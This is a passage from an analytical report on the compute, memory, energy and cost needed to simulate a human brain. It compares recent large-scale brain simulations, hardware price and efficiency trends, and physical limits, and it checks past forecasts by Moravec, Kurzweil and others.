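**24.44 PFlop/s ÷ (18,432 × 0.1206 PFlop/s) = 24.44 ÷ 2,223 ≈ 1.1%**

The peak here is for 64-bit arithmetic. Processors usually have higher peaks in shorter formats, so the share would be even lower measured against those. Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing time but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so the slowdown is unknown. It cannot be worked out from the number of operations either. By the earlier hand count, an event-driven model needs about 10^16 operations per simulated second, so at 24.44 PFlop/s it would run faster than real time. The group does not report achieving this, and CerebroSim probably performs many operations that the count omits.

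| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million, hundreds of compartments each | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | at most 32 | about 1.8% of benchmark speed |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion, integrate-and-fire | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | roughly 0.01–0.04% |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion, integrate-and-fire | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | not reported | 1.1% |

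None of these models emulates a particular brain. CerebroSim takes the number of neurons in each voxel and the likelihood of connections between voxels from brain scans, but it draws the individual connections at random. It also draws their strengths and delays at random, and these never change, so the model cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they considered the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters across a whole brain. The mouse model cannot learn either, and it lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but stressed that running a model does not make it complete or accurate.

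Lu and colleagues went further in comparing their model with a real brain, that of the paper's corresponding author. They adjusted the model to match its simulated brain-scan signals to his, and reached an average correlation of 0.93 while he was at rest. While he rated pictures, the average correlation was 0.53, even though the model's visual input came from his scans. A scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so very different networks could produce the same signal. The model also leaves out learning and synaptic delays, and its neurons have at most about 1,000 inputs on average, compared with up to 10,000 in a real brain.

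These omissions lower both the simulation's cost and its biological accuracy. A synapse that learns has to be rewritten as well as read, which adds memory traffic. Lu and colleagues also found that ten times as many synapses per neuron would need about nine times as much hardware.

### How fast have memory and networks become cheaper?

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured memory as well as arithmetic on Nvidia's data-center GPUs. They distinguish memory capacity, how much data a chip's memory can hold, from memory bandwidth, how fast the chip can read and write that data.

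| What a dollar buys | Yearly growth | Years per factor of ten | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 40.8% | 6.7 | about 940× |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 27 | 5.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 31 | 4.5× |

Adjusting for inflation would add two or three percentage points to each growth rate but hardly change the gap between them. For the fastest chip of each year, memory improved even more slowly, with capacity per dollar growing by 5.8% a year and bandwidth by 5.6%.

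The memory itself improved much faster than this. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the processor. The best HBM chip of that year could move more than twice as much data per second as the best chip of the previous generation. Across all the chips, memory capacity and bandwidth each grew by 23% a year, but launch prices rose by 15% a year, which offset most of the gain.

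Arithmetic speed has grown so much faster than memory bandwidth that, with each new chip, a program must do more calculations per byte to reach the chip's peak speed. The ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth grew by 32.5% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. If memory bandwidth determines how fast a brain model runs, the share of peak speed it reaches on newer chips halves at the same rate. The model still runs faster on newer chips, but only in proportion to their memory bandwidth.

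Memory capacity can matter even more than bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has 270 gigabytes of memory and performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. An event-driven network with 10^15 synapses needs about 10^16 operations per simulated second, which five of these chips could supply at peak speed, or about 450 at 1% of peak. Storing the network's 8,000 terabytes in the chips' own memory would take about 30,000 chips, and doubling their arithmetic speed would not reduce that number. Smaller brains avoid the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single GPU can now simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, so no spikes have to cross a network between chips.

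An important weakness of the per-dollar figures for memory is that they use the price of a whole GPU, which includes Nvidia's profit and matrix units that a spiking model may not need. A machine built for brain simulation could use less arithmetic hardware and cheaper memory. LineShine uses some cheaper memory, with 64 gigabytes of HBM and 512 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory in each node. But Feng and colleagues' program ran fastest with its synapses and their index in HBM, so replacing HBM with cheaper memory would slow it somewhat.

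Memory prices also affect the cost of AI chips more than logic die prices do. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025. At that share, a 10% rise in memory prices would add about 6% to the component cost, while a 10% rise in logic die prices would add little more than 1%. A shortage of memory could therefore raise the price of brain simulation even as transistors get cheaper.

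There is much less evidence on network prices. In a 2023 talk, *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Michael Andregg, who has a background in nanotechnology and optical computing, put the cost of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. Each LineShine node has 1,600 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, so at that price the network for 18,432 nodes would cost about $300 million. One price can't show whether networking is getting cheaper. Andregg expected the computing requirements for emulation to fall over the following five to ten years, but he thought that most estimates overlook communication.

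Adding nodes does not always speed up a simulation proportionally. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes gave 93% of the ideal speedup. At 18,432 nodes, that fell to 71%, because each node had too little calculation left to do while it waited for messages. The whole-brain model still had enough work per node to reach 94% on the full set of nodes, but it would presumably meet the same limit on a larger machine.

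### Could different chips or better software close the gap?

Neuromorphic chips are processors designed to work more like networks of neurons. They typically keep memory close to the circuits that use it and send messages only when a neuron fires. Examples include Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2, which grew out of work at the University of Manchester. This design directly addresses the problems of scattered memory access and tiny messages. Wang and Aimone suggest that brain simulation may eventually have to move from GPUs to such hardware, but they don't support this with measurements at the scale of a human brain.

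The available results show that specialized hardware can help, but for easier problems. NeuroBriefs' *Using Fake Brains to Simulate Real Brains 100 Times Faster* (2026) describes a study in which brain-inspired chips sped up whole-brain models by orders of magnitude. Those models represent the average activity of brain regions rather than individual neurons, so they don't need to store and access trillions of synapses. IBM's simulation of 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses ran on a conventional supercomputer imitating 256 million cores of IBM's neuromorphic TrueNorth chip, although it is sometimes listed with work on the chip itself. It ran 388 times slower than real time.

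Lu and colleagues think that SpiNNaker 2, Loihi and similar chips may have the potential to run large-scale simulations, but that there is not yet enough of this hardware and that the brain's long-range connections would remain difficult. Memory capacity is also an obstacle. Placing memory beside each processing circuit shortens the distance that data travel, but the same number of synapses must still be stored, and memory built into a processor takes up much more silicon per byte than separate memory chips. Neuromorphic chips also sell in far smaller numbers than GPUs, so if costs fall with manufacturing experience, their makers will have fewer opportunities to reduce them.

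Conventional hardware can already run some brain models in real time when their wiring suits it. A Japanese supercomputer took 0.78 seconds to simulate each second of activity in a billion-neuron model of a cat's cerebellum, according to Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier work. The cerebellum has a regular, repeating structure, and most of its neurons have few inputs, so results for it are a poor guide to how quickly the same machine could simulate the cortex.

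Better software has produced larger measured gains for models with realistic wiring. The same survey includes two simulations run on Japan's K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. One took 2,482 seconds to simulate a second of activity in a network with 11.1 trillion synapses, using 82,944 nodes. The other took 322 seconds for 24.5 trillion synapses on 63,504 nodes. Per node, the second program handled about 22 times as many synapses per second. Some of the difference may be because the second model connected neurons according to distance, which could have reduced long-range communication.

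CerebroSim's improvements are easier to separate because Feng and colleagues tested them individually. Real spikes take time to reach their targets, and the program uses that delay to combine small messages and send them early. This made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software. The program also assigns each target neuron to a single thread, or stream of instructions, so two threads never have to take turns updating the same number. Even with these improvements, the simulation reached only about 1% of peak speed, close to the 1.7% limit for synapses calculated above. The comparison is rough, since CerebroSim also updates neurons, but it suggests future gains will have to come from moving fewer bytes for each synapse.

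CerebroSim's synapses are random and never change, so the program doesn't have to store them. When a neuron fires, the program regenerates that neuron's synapses from a formula, using LineShine's matrix circuits to produce the random numbers. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation of a particular person would have to store the synapses, because they hold information that no such formula could reproduce.

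Shorter number formats help brain simulation less than they help AI. Dividing 86 billion neurons among 18,432 nodes leaves about 4.7 million per node, so identifying a synapse's target takes 23 bits. Delays of up to 354 steps take another nine bits, and a 32-bit strength brings the total to 64 bits, the same eight bytes as in the roadmap. Cutting the strength to four bits reduces the total to 36 bits, which saves 44%. The same change would save 88% in an AI model, where a number's position in the grid shows where it belongs.

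Brain models could also make better use of AI chips if they did more of the dense arithmetic those chips perform well. The deep neural network that Beniaguev and co-authors built to imitate a single neuron consists largely of such arithmetic. If many neurons of the same type could share one such network, a chip could load the network's parameters once and reuse them. Progress in matrix units would then benefit brain simulation much as it benefits AI. But imitating every neuron this way could take around 10^21 FLOP/s, 100,000 times as much arithmetic as the event-driven network. Even if the program reached 40% of peak speed instead of 1%, it would need about 2,500 times as much rated computing power, and it would still have to store the strength of every synapse.

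## How far could costs fall once transistors stop shrinking?

Without smaller transistors, computing could still become perhaps a hundred times cheaper, but mostly through one-time savings. Electricity would become a larger share of the cost, because a cheaper chip of the same design still uses as much energy per operation. At present, electricity is less than a tenth of the cost of running an AI chip. But energy is already a serious obstacle for the most detailed brain models, because a simulation that needs 10^25 FLOP/s would use more electricity than the world generates.

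### When might the shrinking stop?

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how fast GPUs could become, using a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The model predicts a GPU's 32-bit speed, excluding matrix units, from its transistor size and number of cores. In the model, transistors shrink at their historical pace until they reach a physical limit, probably between 0.7 and 3 nanometers. Designers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until they reach roughly the lowest number per core that past GPUs have needed. The median dates for reaching these two limits are 2030 and 2033. The model predicts that the best GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

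Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which went into production in 2026, has already passed the lower end of that range. Nvidia lists its 32-bit speed as 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. But Rubin has two main dies, and the speed per die, 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, is still below the range. The prediction that progress will stop can't be tested for several more years.

One weakness of the model is that it treats the names of manufacturing generations, such as 3 nm, as if they were real transistor dimensions. The names used to track the dimensions closely, but the dimensions may stop shrinking well before the names reach 0.7 nm. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 nanometers in the 3 nm generation to 38 by 2037. If transistors shrank that much in both directions, density would rise 1.6-fold,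 compared with about 180-fold under fifteen years of Moore's law.

The model is also of little use for predicting price. In the LessWrong comments on *Predicting GPU performance*, the model's developers explain that they wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to predict. The article does suggest that GPUs at the limit would perform 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar over three years, but this figure appears to leave out the price of the GPU. A chip running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s performs that many operations in total over three years. If it cost $1,000, it would perform 10^19 to 10^20 operations per dollar.

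### What could still lower the cost?

A manufacturer that keeps the same process for decades can pay off its equipment, remove sources of defects and spread its research costs over more wafers. Paying off the equipment lowers costs only once. Learning can keep lowering them for longer, but on an experience curve the yearly savings shrink unless production keeps growing exponentially. Cheaper wafers alone would save little, since the processed silicon in a $40,000 GB300 costs only about $500. Memory and packaging would have to get cheaper too.

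Stacking layers of circuits fits more transistors into the same area and shortens the wires between them, but it makes each transistor cheaper only if an extra layer costs less than a separate chip. Makers of flash memory add layers cheaply by etching holes through hundreds of them at once. Logic circuits are harder to stack because each layer needs its own detailed patterning. Stacked layers are also harder to cool. The GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, or roughly 80 watts per square centimeter of its two dies. Ten such layers at full speed would have to shed ten times as much heat through the same surface. Epoch AI cites an analysis by a writer called Veedrac, who thought density could still rise 20-fold to 100-fold, depending partly on whether stacking works with little overhead for wiring and power. Stacking could therefore lower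 costs for many years as manufacturers learn to add layers, but heat would eventually limit it.

Specialized circuits get more arithmetic out of the same transistors, as matrix units did. Ho and his co-authors' figures allow a rough estimate of how much further this could go. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, switches 1.83 billion times a second and performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That works out at

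**(80 × 10^9 × 1.83 × 10^9) ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 148,000 transistors per operation in each clock cycle**

A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves about ten times as many transistors as the multiplication requires. Removing this overhead could therefore yield at most about a tenfold gain, and only once. A spiking model would gain much less, because memory already limits its speed. It would benefit more from neuromorphic designs that shorten the path to memory.

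Machines could also last longer. Ho and colleagues put a GPU's useful life at about five years, partly because newer models make it obsolete. If new models stopped being better, owners would have less reason to replace old ones. The yearly cost of a machine, as a fraction of its purchase price, is

**r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]**

where r is the return that the money could have earned elsewhere and n is the life in years. With a return of 6.4% and a five-year life, this gives the factor of 0.24 that Epoch AI uses for servers. A 20-year life lowers it to 0.09, which makes the hardware 2.7 times cheaper per year of use. Even a machine that never wore out would cost 6.4% of its price each year, so the saving can never exceed a factor of about four.

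Lower margins would also give a one-off saving. If a chip sells for four times what it costs to make, competition can cut its price at most fourfold. Cloud companies add their own margin. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* estimates that a chip costs $2.26 an hour for the largest data-center operators and $3.00 at retail.

Cheaper power would save the least at present. A B300 and its share of the other equipment use 1.9 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Ho and colleagues give for American industrial customers in 2023, the electricity costs 19 cents an hour. Even free electricity would therefore lower the total hourly cost by only 6–8%. If all the other costs fell 11-fold, electricity would make up half of the total, unless chips also became more efficient.

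Together, a tenfold gain from specialization, a 2.7-fold gain from longer hardware life and a fourfold gain from lower margins would cut costs about 100-fold, equal to about 12 years of growth at 49% a year. That requires every saving to reach its limit and apply to the whole cost. Costs would fall only about 11-fold for a spiking model that gained nothing from better arithmetic circuits. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra expected in 2020 that the price of computing would fall about a millionfold before leveling off, though that estimate includes further transistor shrinking.

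### How quickly has computing become more energy-efficient?

Energy efficiency has improved for as long as electronic computers have existed. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a gain of about a trillion times. This trend is now called Koomey's law. Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance data from Nordhaus, and divided the number of computations each machine could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour.

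Efficiency, like the price of computing, began improving before chips. Among machines built mainly from vacuum tubes, it doubled every 1.35 years. Designers had good reason to reduce heat because it made tubes unreliable, and smaller tubes with lower currents were also faster. With transistors, most of the gain came from shrinking them.

Koomey and colleagues expected the energy efficiency of computing to keep doubling about every year and a half, but the trend had already slowed. Koomey later reanalyzed the same data and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Over twenty years, efficiency grows about 6,800-fold at the old pace and about 200-fold at the new one.

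Later studies found similar or slightly faster growth. Researchers at the University of Granada examined thirty lists of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers from 2008 to 2023 and found that efficiency doubled every 2.29 years (UGR 2024). For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's data-center chips improved faster per watt than per dollar, so electricity has not been replacing hardware as the main cost.

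The energy efficiency of 64-bit arithmetic has almost stopped improving. The most efficient supercomputer of November 2024 performed 72.7 billion operations per joule (TOP500, 2024). The leader in June 2026 performed 73.3 billion, less than 1% more (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). Both use Nvidia's GH200 chip.

### How much electricity would a simulated brain use?

A joule is one watt for one second, so dividing a chip's power by its speed gives the energy per operation. The table lists this energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units. The power of a Rubin GPU is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives 1.8 kilowatts as first announced and 2.3 kilowatts in a later, unofficial report.

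| Hardware | Power | 16-bit operations per second | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 9.9 × 10^14 | 0.71 |
| B300 | 1,200 W | 2.25 × 10^15 | 0.53 |
| B300 with its share of other equipment | 1,900 W | 2.25 × 10^15 | 0.84 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 2.5 × 10^15 | 0.56 |
| Rubin | 1,800–2,300 W | 4 × 10^15 | 0.45–0.58 |
| Data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 100 MW | 1.6 × 10^20 | 0.63 |

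Half a picojoule is therefore about right for a current chip by itself, and a whole data center uses somewhat more. The last row may be optimistic. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects better power management to let the same power supply run up to 40% more GPUs. Without that improvement, the last row's figure could be nearer 0.9.

At half a picojoule per operation and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, brain simulations running in real time would need the following.

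| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Power | Compared with a brain's 20 watts | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 0.5 megawatts | 25,000 times | $50 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 5 gigawatts | 250 million times | $500,000 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 5 terawatts | 250 billion times | $500 million |

Half a megawatt is roughly what 400 American homes use. Five gigawatts would take five of the one-gigawatt data centers priced earlier. That could soon be possible, since the largest data center's power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Five terawatts is more than the world's average electricity generation of about 3.5 terawatts, or a little over 30,000 terawatt-hours a year. The world's total energy use, including fuel for transport and heating, was about 16 terawatts in 2021, based on a figure in Ho and colleagues' summary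 of their paper. Running the simulation at a hundredth of normal speed would reduce the power to 50 gigawatts, but each simulated hour would use just as much electricity.

These figures assume that the program runs at peak speed and that only arithmetic uses energy. For a spiking network, fetching data from memory matters much more. Ho and colleagues put the cost of reading one bit from main memory at about five picojoules, ten times as much as a whole 16-bit operation. If each of 10^15 synapses takes up 64 bits and receives one spike a second, an event-driven program uses

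**10^15 × 64 × 5 × 10^-12 ≈ 320,000 watts**

on reading synapses, and only about 5,000 watts on its 10^16 operations. Half a megawatt is therefore a reasonable estimate for an event-driven network, though for a different reason from the one in the table. A program that fetched every synapse from main memory every millisecond would use about 320 megawatts.

The number of chips can raise this further. Holding the synapses in fast memory would take about 28,000 Rubin GPUs, which could draw 64 megawatts at full power. They would draw less in practice because most of their arithmetic circuits would be idle.

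Power use also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. On the leading supercomputers, each 64-bit operation takes about 14 picojoules. At that efficiency, a model that needed 64-bit precision throughout would use 14 megawatts at 10^18 FLOP/s and 140 gigawatts at 10^22.

### How much more efficient can conventional chips become?

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the standard type of digital circuit. They argue that almost all the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

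**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

Capacitance is the charge a wire holds per volt. The calculation uses 4-bit numbers, which need the least circuitry. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, so the calculation assumes at least 30 switches per operation, and up to 3,000 to allow for control circuits. Each switch must use 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, well above the Landauer limit, to keep random heat from causing too many errors. Wires between neighboring transistors could be as short as 12.5 nanometers, and the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

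In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Sampling across the full ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. That is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations, because a multiplier's energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. A chip at this estimate would be about 200 times as efficient as the H100 and 150 times as efficient as a chip that uses half a picojoule per operation. Ho and colleagues' summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate in about 15 years, and the ends of the range in about 11 and 20.

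| Energy per 16-bit operation | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chips (0.5 picojoules) | 0.5 megawatts | 5 gigawatts | 5 terawatts |
| Central estimate of the CMOS limit | 3.4 kilowatts | 34 megawatts | 34 gigawatts |
| Landauer limit, one bit erased per operation | 0.003 watts | 30 watts | 30 kilowatts |

Even if the hardware were free, running the electrophysiological model at the CMOS limit would cost about $3,400 an hour in electricity at current prices, and running the metabolome model would cost $3.4 million an hour. The spiking network's arithmetic would cost 34 cents an hour, but that estimate leaves out reads from main memory, which use most of the network's energy. The estimate also excludes optical connections, circuits that calculate inside memory, and analog computing, any of which could beat the limit for some programs.

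The Landauer limit is far lower, but a conventional chip could not get close to the last row, because even a minimal 16-bit multiplication switches hundreds of transistors and most of that switching erases information. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) combines Koomey's trend with random scenarios for the arrival of brain emulation. In the model, efficiency increasingly approaches or passes the Landauer limit after 2050, at which point the trend has to slow unless computers stop erasing information. In most scenarios, an emulation uses much more energy than a human brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production. The model treats efficiency and computing power as unrelated, but Sandberg thinks they would probably improve together, which would make the most extreme combinations less likely.

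Cooling the computer does not reduce the minimum total energy it needs if the heat must be pumped back out to room temperature. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling from 300 kelvin (about room temperature) to 3 kelvin lowers it a hundredfold. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300 kelvin, which cancels the entire saving. A lower temperature helps only if the computer can release its heat into surroundings that are already cold, such as deep space.

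### Could reversible computing avoid the Landauer limit?

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, not to computing in general. An "and" gate takes two bits and produces one. If the output is 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate flips its second bit whenever its first bit is 1, and applying it again restores the original pair.

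In 1973 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run this way. The computer saves its intermediate results as it calculates, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. This method avoids erasing the intermediate results, but it takes more steps and memory.

The circuits must also save the energy physically. A conventional chip charges its wires abruptly, then drains them and loses the stored energy as heat. Reversible chips raise and lower the voltage gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply, a technique called adiabatic switching. When charging is slow, the loss is approximately

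**CV² × (RC ÷ T)**

where C is the capacitance, V the voltage, R the resistance and T the time taken. Charging ten times more slowly loses a tenth as much energy. Leakage limits the benefit, because a slower circuit has more time to leak.

This trade makes little economic sense today. If each chip runs at a tenth of the speed, the same overall speed takes ten times as many chips. That multiplies the cost of hardware, the largest expense, by ten to save at most 6–8% of the total. Reversible computing becomes attractive only when hardware is very cheap compared with electricity, or when heat prevents denser designs such as tall stacks from running at full speed.

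Test chips have so far shown only that the principle works in small circuits, not that a complete processor could beat conventional ones on useful programs. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing demonstrated a chip that recovered part of the energy its circuits used, including in an adder. Ho and colleagues note that engineers must substantially rework circuits to keep signals in step in adiabatic designs, and they left such designs out of their estimate.

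### What can physics say without a trend?

Some arguments about simulated minds don't depend on forecasts of prices or efficiency. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) considers what a technologically mature civilization could compute and argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before reaching that stage, almost none of those that reach it run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument requires that mature civilizations could run a huge number of these simulations, but it doesn't matter when they could do so.

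Bostrom estimated the computation in all of human history from 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. The paper gives a total of 10^33 to 10^36 operations, though the inputs multiply to about ten times more. The difference hardly matters, because the planet-sized computer Bostrom considers would perform about 10^42 operations per second and could simulate every human life in a tiny fraction of a second with either total.

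The conclusion also holds for much higher estimates of what a brain simulation requires. Everyone's lives add up to about 1.5 × 10^20 seconds. At 10^22 operations per second for each brain, the planet-sized computer would need about 1.5 seconds to simulate them all, and at 10^25 it would need 25 minutes. The task becomes hopeless only if the simulation has to model single molecules, which would require 10^43 operations per second for each brain and take about 50 trillion years.

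Heat is a bigger problem for the planet-sized computer than speed. Sandberg cites a calculation that a computer using single atoms as bits could perform up to 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, which would allow a planet far more than 10^42 per second. But a sphere the size of Earth at room temperature can radiate only about 2 × 10^17 watts, enough to erase about 8 × 10^37 bits a second at the Landauer limit. A machine that performed 10^42 operations per second would therefore have to be mostly reversible, or spread out over a much larger surface. Within that heat limit, a planet-sized computer that erased a thousand bits per operation could still perform Bostrom's 10^36 operations in about 12 seconds.

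Reasoning of this kind can show that no known physical limit on computing rules out simulating enormous numbers of human brains, down to the chemistry inside neurons. It assumes that someone could find the right program, and Bostrom also assumes that a computer running it would have a mind. The calculation doesn't include a rate of progress, so its result would be the same whether such a computer were a century or a million years away.

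Physical limits set the minimum energy a given computation needs, but the price of that energy depends on how much of it a society can produce. Sandberg points out that a rich enough civilization might afford vast amounts of computing even if efficiency had stopped improving.

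## What did earlier forecasts assume about hardware, and how have they held up?

Forecasts made between 1998 and 2015 put the arrival of brain-scale hardware anywhere from 2004 to 2087. The range is wide because forecasters disagreed about how much computation a brain requires and assumed different budgets and price trends. Compared with prices in late 2025, forecasts of arithmetic per dollar were roughly right when they allowed for growth to slow from its late-1990s pace, and too early when they expected that pace to continue or accelerate. Forecasts of memory were much too optimistic.

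Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, asked when a $1,000 computer would be fast enough. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked the same about the world's fastest supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom later priced an emulation at several levels of detail, and Grace repeated the exercise with newer prices. All of them used some version of the same calculation:

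**years to wait = log₁₀(speed required ÷ speed the budget buys now) × years per factor of ten**

| Forecast | Operations per second | Budget | Years per factor of ten | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 3.3 when he wrote | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | One of the fastest supercomputers | 3.3–5 | 2004–2008 (low), 2015–2024 (high) |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 4, shortening to 3 | 2023 |
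| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, ordinary computers | 10^18 to 10^25 | $1 million | 6.4 | 2042–2087 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, supercomputers | 10^18 to 10^25 | $1 million (as labeled) | 3.7 | 2019–2044 |
| Grace, 2015 | 10^18 to 10^25 | $100 an hour | 4 | 2027–2055 |

Several of these forecasters argued that an error in estimating the required computing power hardly matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a tenfold error would shift the date by about five years, and Kurzweil wrote that errors of several factors of ten would shift the dates only slightly. The shifts are that small only at the growth rates they assumed. At the pace AI Impacts measured for graphics processors in the 2010s, a tenfold error would shift the date by 10 to 16 years.

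### A brain for $1,000

Moravec chose a budget of $1,000 because he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do a person's work. Grace considers $1 million more realistic, since a computer that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker would be worth about that much. The larger budget brings the forecast date forward by a little over a decade.

In 1999 an Apple iBook cost $1,600 and ran at a little over 500 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 from that point takes about 18 doublings in computing power per dollar. One doubling a year would have reached the target around 2018, and one every 18 months would reach it around 2027. Moravec reported yearly doubling in the late 1990s but predicted only that home computers would reach the target before 2030, which allowed for a slowdown.

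He was about right on arithmetic speed. He had asked for 10^14 instructions per second, which converts to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips had a peak speed of about 7 to 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. But that $1,000 covered one-fortieth of a $40,000 data-center chip, not a home computer. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same share delivers only about 2 × 10^12 operations per second, which is 15 to 50 times too slow, although consumer graphics cards do better.

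Moravec was wrong about computer memory. He estimated that a brain holds 100 terabytes, at one byte per synapse, and expected computers to continue to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as they had since the first electronic machines. Bostrom made the same assumption and concluded that speed, not memory, would be the bottleneck. Nvidia's B300 has one byte for every 8,300 operations per second. If a GB300 has as much memory as a B300, $1,000 worth of GB300s comes with about seven gigabytes, roughly 15,000 times less than Moravec's estimate for a brain. Ordinary memory costs less per byte, so a machine built to simulate a brain would have a smaller shortfall.

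The date in the 1998 paper had also stayed much the same despite large changes in the assumptions behind it. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s he thought 10^12 operations per second would be enough. In the mid-1980s he raised this to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s he wanted 10^14 from a $1,000 computer, yet still expected it by about 2030 because computer prices had begun to fall faster.

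Grace suggests that Moravec later postponed the date because price declines had slowed. The evidence is the 2008 version of his *Rise of the Robots* in *Scientific American*, in which he writes that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990 and that closing the remaining gap would take 20 or 30 years. But the sentence about cost reductions is already in the original 1999 version, and it refers to the computers that researchers used to control robots. Before 1990, those computers became cheaper and smaller but no faster, and afterwards they became faster instead. In both versions, Moravec writes that computing power at a given price doubled every year in the 1990s, and he predicts robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

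Growth in speed per dollar had still slowed by 2008. The updated article mentions a $1,099 MacBook that ran at about 10,000 MIPS. It delivered roughly 29 times the iBook's speed per dollar eight or nine years later, which means speed per dollar doubled about every 21 months.

### Why Kurzweil's date was too early

Kurzweil had the same $1,000 budget but a requirement 200 times higher, and still arrived at an earlier date than Moravec's limit of 2030. He could do so because he expected growth itself to speed up. He fitted a curve to the speed and price of 49 machines from the twentieth century:

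**calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11]**

The forecast follows a double exponential curve, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, from about 14 months in 2000 to a predicted value of under 11 months by 2025. The curve reaches 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in late 2023, and it predicts that the same speed will cost one cent by 2037.

The curve predicts about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 by the end of 2025. AI chips delivered less than a thousandth of that at 16-bit precision, and inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of the shortfall. Hardware that met his requirement of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second still cost $200,000 to $300,000. The curve was also too optimistic for Moravec's lower requirement of 10^14, which it predicted would cost $1,000 by 2017, about nine years before AI chips came close to that price.

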